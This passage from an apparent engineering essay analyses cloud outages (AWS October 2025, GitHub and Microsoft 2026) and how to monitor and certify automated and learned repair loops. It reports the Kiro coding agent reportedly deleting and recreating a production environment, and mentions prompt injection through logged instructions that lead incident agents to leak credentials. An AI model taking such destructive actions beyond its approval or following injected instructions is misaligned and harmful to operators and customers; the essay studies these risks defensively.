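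The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. In control terms, the empty record was an equilibrium, and only people could move the system out of it. Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 AM and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM.

A proof for this automation would have had to assume that a plan is still the newest when an Enactor writes it. The one-time check guaranteed this only at the start, and nothing limited the time between the check and the write. Repeating the check as part of each write would remove that gap.

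#### Collapse after the repair

The next failure began when DynamoDB recovered. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines, and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the DNS fault. Running virtual machines were unaffected, but a server can't accept new ones without a lease.

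At 2:25 AM, the manager began to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original fault was over. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the manager's hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM, three hours after the DNS repair, every server had a lease.

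As a hypothetical example, suppose a manager handles 100 lease requests per second, and a request expires after 300 seconds. If 20,000 servers ask at once, all of them succeed, because the last one waits only 200 seconds. If 70,000 ask at once, the manager serves 30,000 before the other 40,000 requests expire. Those servers ask again, but if the manager works through the expired requests first, it takes 400 seconds to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then. Emptying the queue breaks the cycle because the manager can then start on requests that haven't expired.

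The assumption that failed in this outage was the limit on disturbances. A certifier looking at ordinary days might have seen a few leases expire at a time and set the limit accordingly. But a shared dependency made leases expire across the fleet, and more were lost as the DNS fault continued. A limit on failures per cycle should therefore come with a list of the shared dependencies that could cause more failures than it allows.

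#### Health checks that alternated

By 6:21 AM, the program that distributes network settings had fallen behind because of a backlog from the delayed launches. New virtual machines started without working network connections. The health checker for Amazon's Network Load Balancer brought them into service anyway, so checks sometimes failed even though the load balancer's nodes and the machines behind them were healthy. A failed check removed capacity from DNS, and the next successful check returned it.

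This alternation put more load on the health checker, which slowed down and triggered automatic failover between data-centre zones. The failover took even more capacity out of service, and customers whose remaining capacity was too small for their load got connection errors. The errors began at 5:30 AM, and monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back and resolved the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM.

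The service worked better during those hours without one of its repair loops. Other loops had acted on the same bad measurements. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused the termination of machines that Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, depended on, while launches of new machines were still impaired.

Redshift, a data warehouse service, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the new machines couldn't launch, so the affected clusters stayed unavailable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

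An incomplete fault model caused a smaller failure. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system if it failed to respond, but the system returned invalid responses instead, which locked out legitimate users.

#### What AWS changed

The announced changes address some of the false premises more directly than others.

| Premise | When it was false | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
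| A plan is still the newest when an Enactor writes it | 11:48 PM | Planner and Enactor switched off worldwide until engineers fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans |
| Only a limited number of servers need leases at once | 2:25 to 5:28 AM | Tests that exercise the lease-recovery process |
| Network settings reach new machines promptly | 6:21 to 10:36 AM | Throttling based on the length of the queue |
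| A failed check means broken capacity | 5:30 to 9:36 AM | A limit on the capacity one load balancer can remove during failover |
| A replacement starts when a loop orders one | 11:48 PM to 1:50 PM, at least in part | None specific to this premise |

The limit on removing capacity, which AWS calls a "velocity control mechanism", reduces the harm that false alarms can do, though it doesn't make health checks more accurate. Its value depends on whether it limits the total removed as well as the speed of removal. If the replica service could remove 5 of its 100 replicas every ten seconds, continuing false alarms would leave it with fewer than 60 in 90 seconds, but engineers needed 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection to switch failover off.

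A barrier condition slows removals and also sets a minimum number of healthy machines, which would have worked well for this fault. Unlike the faulty count in the earlier filter example, this check reported healthy machines as broken, so a filter would have underestimated the margin and stopped removals early. The drawback is that some machines that really are broken stay in service.

Conventional automation caused these failures, and AWS attributes none of them to a learned component. Replacing the decision rule with a trained policy would not have made the guarantees' assumptions true.

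### The Kiro incident

A smaller AWS interruption did involve a learned component. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the 13-hour interruption followed changes that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and the engineers had not required the usual second approval.

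Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also said in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

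The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Too little is public about the earlier disruption to audit it.

A certifier doesn't have to settle whether the agent or the engineer was at fault in the Cost Explorer incident, because Baheri and Wei's guarantee covers both cases. But the guarantee assumes that the controller can take only permitted actions, and if Amazon is right about the access controls, that assumption was false. An operator can check the assumption by trying forbidden commands with the agent's credentials in a test copy of the system.

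Whether the reported action violates a guarantee also depends on the property chosen. An agent that deletes an environment and rebuilds it correctly 13 hours later satisfies eventually stable reconciliation, which sets no deadline. A reach-avoid property with a deadline and a minimum level of service would rule out this repair.

### Outages in 2026

On 17 August 2026, GitHub had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's write-up, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), traces the outage to an autoscaler that measured the load on a service but not on its sidecar, a helper program that handles the service's network traffic. The unmeasured sidecar load is an example of the hidden-state problem described earlier. When the sidecar reached its limit, the autoscaler added no capacity, and the overload spread to the load balancers.

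Retries then made the outage worse. A bug in the code editor VS Code increased requests to one login service from 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers couldn't update every user's editor during an outage, so they blocked the requests at the load balancer and let them back in gradually. If a certifier had assumed at most three retries per request, this bug in software outside the data centre would have made the assumption false.

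*GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no code or configuration change caused the outage. Demand had outgrown capacity, with monthly commits rising from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The autoscaler's faulty setting was presumably harmless until then.

Nine days later, GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, failed when its database received more writes than it could handle. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* that the throttles meant to prevent this were set about 10% too high, and that switching to a backup database didn't fully restore the service. A throttle that admits 10% more than the service can handle violates a drift condition.

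Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 began when a hidden Windows defect made network gateway servers unresponsive under increased load. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak, a combination within normal operating limits. The service automatically moved traffic away from the unresponsive servers, and CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that this overloaded servers that were still working.

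In the replica example, this is like certifying recovery from 20 failures by assuming that each replica can answer 100 requests per second, when a defect limits it to 90. At 8,000 requests per second, the service needs 89 replicas instead of 80, so it can lose only 11. The disturbance stays within its limit, but the region of attraction is smaller than assumed in the proof.

Sources differ even on the length of that outage. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses measured internet traffic, puts it at almost 18 hours. It lasted nearly 24 hours according to the times in Microsoft's final report, as given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A certifier checking a recovery deadline should first decide whether recovery means normal traffic or the end of all customer impact.

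AI's role in another group of November outages is disputed. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that AI models had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the fixes, and that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team had linked botched patches to outages at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) objected that official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator contradicted the anonymous sources behind a similar press report. Six days later, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that the chief executive had blamed real-time security patching. That supports the patching explanation for one bank, but not for the other organisations. In Forlini's account, people approved and applied the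 patches, so these outages are not evidence about agents that repair systems on their own.

As of August 2026, a large outage made worse by an agent's failed repairs had been predicted but had not yet happened. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents until one meets a problem it can't handle and keeps trying. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since. The Kiro incident resembles this on a small scale, since a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

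### Counting metastable failures

A single outage can show that a premise fails, but not how often. The best-known count of metastable failures is in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), the study of 22 cases at 11 organisations mentioned earlier. The researchers found 21 of the cases by going through hundreds of public incident reports.

At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and load spikes appeared in about 35% of the incidents. Because 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger, a proof that assumes one disturbance at a time would not have applied to them. Engineers recovered by directly reducing load in over 55% of cases. The longest outage lasted more than three days.

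These percentages cover failures serious enough for a public report. Huang and colleagues used their own judgment where reports lacked detail, and they marked several cases as only plausibly metastable. The count is several years old, although *The Ghost in the Datacenter* still used it in March 2026. More recent research has focused on theory, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply theirs to three case studies but don't provide a new count.

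*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a larger collection, could support such an audit. It contains 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Microsoft Azure and two Google services. Its categories include cascading failures and exhausted resources, but someone would have to reread the reports to find out which failures sustained themselves. The collection lists 911 root causes and 832 mitigations, so about one report in eight has no recorded remedy. For those incidents, an audit can't establish whether an automated repair helped.

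### What incident reports leave out

Public reports often omit details an audit needs. GitHub published its account of the August 17 outage within about a day but didn't describe how engineers diagnosed the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, would have liked to know whether the autoscaling policy was older than the sidecars and whether traffic rose suddenly or gradually. The answers would show whether a premise was false from the start or became false later. Operators can answer such questions about their own outages from internal records.

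Companies also decide how to describe a cause. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document on outages at its online shop had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted it before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Database labels can be just as uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records Amazon's denial in the Kiro case, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. A count of "AI-caused outages" could therefore change because incidents were relabelled, even if no new facts about them emerged.

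A false premise before an outage may also be a coincidence. Hochstein points out that large systems always contain hidden defects but still run most of the time. Suppose health data was too old in nine out of ten outages. Its age explains little if it is also too old in nine out of ten ordinary hours, but is a strong warning sign if that happens in only one ordinary hour in a thousand. Outage reports cover only outages, so the operator has to measure how often the data is too old in ordinary hours from logs of ordinary days.

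The largest gap in outage reports is that they omit successful repairs, so we can't calculate a loop's failure rate from them alone. A loop that appears in three reports has a failure rate of 0.3% if it made 1,000 repairs in that time, but 0.0003% if it made a million. Companies rarely publish the number of repairs, and an outage that a loop prevented leaves no report.

Published accounts of successes tend to be selected examples. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnosed a night-time fault in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to decide what to do. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The account is evidence that an agent can help with diagnosis, but it doesn't include a failure rate for repairs. To estimate one, an operator would have to log every repair the loop attempts, including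 those that nobody noticed because they worked.

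## Running a certified loop and knowing when the certificate has lapsed

Repair logs record how often a loop has failed, but not whether the premises of its proof still hold. A loop can work well for months after one of them has stopped being true. An operator therefore has to measure the premises while the loop runs and decide in advance what happens when one fails.

### Turning premises into measurements

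In the replica proof, the next shortfall is at most half the current one plus 10 new failures. An operator can test this in every cycle by computing the prediction error

r(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5 x(t)

and raising an alarm when it exceeds 10. Suppose the shortfall goes from 8 to 16. That is still inside the certified region, which ends at 20, but r is 12, so a premise has failed. The monitor doesn't have to know whether a power cut or a broken restart command caused the excess, because the bound on the shortfall depends only on r.

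This threshold can miss a loop that has stopped repairing. If the shortfall stays at 20, r is exactly 10 in every cycle, so no alarm sounds even though the service isn't recovering. Counting new failures separately solves this, because r should equal that count. If r stays at 10 while no new replicas fail, the restarts aren't working.

The stability limit gives the threshold for delay. With ten-second cycles, a gain of K = 0.5 tolerates a delay of 20 seconds, K = 0.4 tolerates 30 and K = 0.2 tolerates 70. A measurement's timestamp understates the delay. A count of healthy replicas may be one second old and still include a replica that froze 25 seconds ago, because Kubernetes waits for three failed checks. If a restart then takes 40 seconds instead of the ten the equation allows, the total delay can reach six steps. That rules out K = 0.5 from the start and leaves K = 0.2 with one step to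 spare. The formula also assumes a constant delay, so the alarm should sound well before the limit.

A learned controller also needs a check on how unfamiliar the situation is. In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, Gohil, Dev and colleagues examined models that balance resources in Google's fleet and found that they perform poorly on data unlike their training data. They propose using Bayesian models, which estimate their own uncertainty, to detect such data. Checking the range of each input separately isn't enough, because the records may contain shortfalls of 10 and loads of 8,000 requests per second but never both at once. The check should also cover proposed actions. If the logs show restarts of at most five replicas at a time, a proposal to restart 30 is outside the data even when conditions are familiar.

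| Premise | Measurement | Threshold for the replica loop |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 failures per cycle, and repairs work | Prediction error r | 10, and no more than the count of new failures |
| Delay within the stability limit | Time from a failure to the effect of its repair, minus one cycle | 20 seconds at K = 0.5, 70 seconds at K = 0.2 |
| State inside the certified region | Shortfall after the worst possible next cycle | 20 |
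| Each replica answers 100 requests per second | Regular load test of one replica | 100 requests per second |
| The fitted model still applies | Shortfall compared with the largest on record | One third above the record |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the system exposes the relevant facts. The autoscaler in GitHub's August outage had no measurement of the overloaded sidecar, so no threshold on its inputs would have helped. The paper also warns that a threshold found by testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. In the table, the delay limits follow from a theorem, while the limit of one third depends on an assumption about how sharply the real system can change.

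Thresholds also produce false alarms. A loop that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so one false alarm per 1,000 checks means about nine a day. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about one in 116 days if the errors are independent. But ten more replicas may fail in the ten seconds before the second alarm, so near the edge of the region the monitor has to act on the first.

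### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor lets an advanced, unverified controller run the system and switches to a simple, verified fallback when necessary. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) says the monitor should reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. It only has to judge whether the fallback could recover from a command's result, not whether the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated new control software and a secondary controller derived from the 747's, a design with over 25 years of use. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

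For the replica service, let the fallback be the hand-written loop that restores half the shortfall per cycle. It can recover from a shortfall of up to 20. Suppose the learned controller sometimes takes m replicas out of service to restart them. With up to 10 failures in the same cycle, the next shortfall is at most x + m + 10, so the monitor should leave the learned controller in charge only if

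x + m ≤ 10.

When the shortfall is 9, a proposal to restart four more replicas fails this test. If the monitor allowed it, the next shortfall could be 23, and the fallback would take over with 77 replicas that can answer 7,700 requests per second when 8,000 arrive. The fallback's proof doesn't cover that state, and the service would collapse even with the verified fallback in control. If the monitor instead switches to the fallback immediately, the next shortfall is at most 14.5. A shortfall that starts at 20 or below never exceeds 20, whichever controller is in charge.

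The rule limits the learned controller to half of the region to leave room for one bad cycle. If the monitor's information is a cycle old, 20 replicas could fail before the fallback acts, and the learned controller couldn't safely restart even one.

The fallback's region can depend on conditions such as load. At 6,000 requests per second, the service can lose 40 replicas without overload. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use this dependence to intervene less often. They compute a region for each range of conditions before deployment. At run time, the monitor accepts a state only if it lies in the regions for all conditions that could occur before the fallback finishes recovering. If the load might reach 7,000 requests per second during a recovery, the monitor would let the service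 lose at most 30 replicas.

They tested the design on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, using a controller trained to imitate example driving. In a simulation with the same equations as the certificate, the monitor only had to look one step ahead. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how much further ahead it must look when the equations leave something out. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between actions.

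Their monitor returns control to the learned controller only when the Lyapunov function is well below the level that defines the fallback's core region. This gap, called *hysteresis*, prevents rapid switching. The replica service could hand over to the fallback above 10 and return control at 5. Slower cycling is still possible because nothing requires the learned controller to reduce the shortfall, so it could push the service back above 10 every time the fallback brings it to 5. An operator can limit the number of handovers per day and leave the fallback in control once that limit is reached.

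A fault can also change the system so much that the region is wrong. If a bad release lowers each replica's capacity from 100 to 90 requests per second, the service can lose only 11 replicas, so a handover at 15 lost replicas comes too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds another trigger. Its monitor estimates how far the system's behaviour departs from the model and hands over when the estimate passes a threshold, even if the state looks safe. The fallback tolerates such changes, but its proof requires known limits on their size and a minimum time between faults. The proof also assumes that sensors and actuators never fail, which can easily be false during an outage.

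### When the fallback needs what has failed

To replace a replica, the fallback may need a software image from a registry, valid credentials and a service that launches machines. If any of these is unavailable, no replacement starts, and the shortfall follows x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t). The fallback then can't reduce the shortfall, whatever its starting size, so it has no region of attraction beyond the goal itself. Redshift's automation had this problem in October 2025, when it tried to replace machines while new ones couldn't launch.

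AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that fallback strategies can cause more problems than they fix, and that a bad one may take years to do visible damage. Amazon almost never uses them, according to the author's 2019 summary of the same title in A Nickel's Worth. This is a serious objection to copying Simplex from aircraft to cloud services. An operator can partly answer it by putting the fallback in charge for an hour every week, so that ordinary operation tests it, and by cutting off, in a test copy, each service the fallback depends on.

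Spare capacity that is already running depends on fewer services. With 20 spare replicas and one failure a minute, the replica service needs no repair for 20 minutes. A fallback can also just stop automatic actions, as Amazon's engineers did when they switched off failover. That limits further damage but leaves the existing fault for people to repair.

Sha also requires that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the fallback, and that the fallback always runs on time. An agent with an operator's full permissions violates the first requirement because it could delete the fallback.

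### Safeguards for learned components in servers

*SOL*, a framework built by Microsoft researchers (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), provides similar protections for the small programs that manage each server in a data centre. The researchers counted 77 such programs in the Azure cloud and judged that the classes making up 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself. SOL runs prediction and action in separate loops, so if the model is slow or has crashed, the action loop still runs on schedule and can choose a safe default.

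Developers have to supply four safeguards:

- A validity check rejects bad measurements before the model learns from them.
- An accuracy check replaces the model's predictions with defaults while the model performs badly.
- Every prediction has an expiry time, after which the action loop must not rely on it.
- A separate check on the server's behaviour, such as how long customers' programs wait for a processor, stops the learned component if it does harm.

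Developers also write a clean-up function that any operator can call to stop the program and restore normal settings without knowing how it works. The researchers injected faults into programs that adjust processor speed and lend out idle processor cores.

| Injected fault | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model always chooses the highest processor speed | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
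| Predictions stop for 30 seconds | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |
| 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| The core-lending model learns from misleading data | The slowest responses take up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |

These effects are large, but they come from tests on a single server with faults the researchers chose. The researchers set most thresholds by experiment, and no stability proof supports those values. The task is also easier than remediation, because returning a processor to its normal speed is always possible and nearly harmless, while a service that is already down has no comparable default to return to.

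*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises SOL for tying each check to one learned program, which makes it hard to state goals that several programs affect together. It proposes *guardrails* for operating systems. A developer writes a property and a response, and a compiler turns them into a monitor inside the operating system. The properties cover inputs (whether they resemble the training data), outputs (whether they are legal, and stable under small changes) and results (whether the policy beats a simple rule, and whether its benefits justify the computation it uses). The monitor can respond by reporting the problem, replacing the model with a fallback, retraining the model, or lowering the priority of other work.

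Saxena and colleagues use the example of LinnOS, a model that predicts slow disk accesses so that the system can use another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often wrong predictions send requests to a slow disk, and it switches the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their test, average delays fell after the guardrail switched the model off. The published rule has no condition for switching it back on. SOL handles this better, since a rejected model keeps learning and predicting in the background until its accuracy recovers. Saxena and colleagues also warn that several guardrails can form a feedback loop in which correcting one violation causes another, so a certifier has to include guardrails among the interacting loops.

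### Widening authority in stages

Operators can expand a learned controller's authority in stages, based on how it performs. At each stage, they learn something they couldn't have learned from the previous one.

| Stage | What the controller may do | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose actions while the existing rule acts | How the service responds to its actions |
| Read-only diagnosis | Query live systems and report causes to engineers | Whether it can repair anything |
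| Reversible actions | Restart, reroute or add capacity within limits | Rare incidents, and damage that undo can't reverse |
| Wider powers | Act on data, permissions or many machines at once | Incidents unlike any so far |

Shadow mode can't reveal instability because the controller's proposals aren't carried out. With K = 0.5 and a three-step delay, each proposal looks sensible by itself, and the swings appear only when the controller's actions change its later measurements. The first live trials therefore need to be limited to a small part of the fleet, with a fallback in place.

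tianpan.co's *Let the agent answer the page first* (2026) recommends starting with an agent that only narrates an incident, and attaching evidence that an engineer can verify in under thirty seconds to every claim. But reading is not free of risk. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, describes how an attacker can make an application log a malicious instruction, which the agent then reads and follows, possibly leaking passwords or customer data.

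Many of the agents that companies described in 2026 diagnose faults and leave the repair to people. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by the triage agent at AWS's Kiro team are reads. This vendor-reported figure measures activity rather than risk, since the other 3.1% of calls could do all the damage. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a similar system that Microsoft uses in production. The system runs read-only queries with the permissions of the engineer who asked, and it reached a mitigation in over 90% of 61 past incidents held back for testing.

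AWS sells an agent that investigates incidents and drafts repair plans, but someone still has to write, test and deploy the fix. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes agents that take an alert as far as a proposed code change without routine human help. In Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, NeuBird's president says its agent can roll out security patches by itself, subject to customers' policies and approvals. These are companies' accounts of their own products. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), saying that language models are excellent at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation.

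Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed a week of interactive command-line sessions with Amazon's Kiro. Kiro asked for permission on 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start. Kiro can now have a language model approve routine actions, block those it judges unsafe and ask the user about the rest. Budichenko argues that people rubber-stamp what an AI suggests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since most requests may have been harmless. An operator can test for rubber-stamping by including known bad proposals in a drill and counting how many the reviewers, human or not, reject.

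### How many clean repairs are enough

Moving to the next stage requires evidence that failures are rare. If each repair fails with probability p, the chance of n independent repairs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. What remains is

p ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A record of 300 repairs without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1%, and supporting a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 such repairs. One failure in 300 repairs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

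The repairs also have to be independent. If the 300 came from ten incidents, each with the same bug in 30 replicas, n is closer to ten, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The repairs have to resemble future ones too. If 290 restarted one replica and ten dealt with the loss of many, the bound for large losses is again 26%. Correct diagnoses don't count toward n, which includes only repairs.

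Time is often the tighter limit. At two repairs a day, 300 repairs take 150 days. An operator who replaces the language model every 90 days sees at most 180 repairs by each version, so the bound stays above 1.6% unless evidence from the old version carries over. Even a rate of 1% would mean a failed repair every 50 days on average. That may be acceptable for restarts, but not for deleting data. For deletion, a shield certificate that forbids the action gives stronger assurance than any realistic number of clean repairs.

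### When to prove it again

Some lapses are temporary. If measurements arrive late for a minute, the learned controller can resume once the delay is back under its limit and the state is inside the certified region. Other changes make the model or the proof wrong until someone revises it:

- **A new controller**, including a retrained network, a new language model or an edited prompt. A certificate for the whole loop has to be checked again. A safety filter or shield proof still holds if the permitted actions are the same.
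- **New timing**, such as a different health-check interval or slower restarts. The delay limit needs recalculating.
- **New capacity or load**, such as a release that slows each replica. This moves the edge of the region of attraction.
- **New powers**, including extra commands, wider permissions or a larger limit on removals.
- **A new neighbour**, such as another repair loop or a change in how clients retry. The small-gain and pairwise checks need repeating.
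- **A new dependency of the fallback**, even if the fallback's own code is unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should record which evidence each safety claim depends on, so that an update requires new evidence only for the claims it affects. A component that still meets its agreed interface needs only a local check, while a change to the interface can invalidate several claims. The record has to include trends as well as deployments. GitHub blamed its August outage on growing demand, not a code or configuration change.
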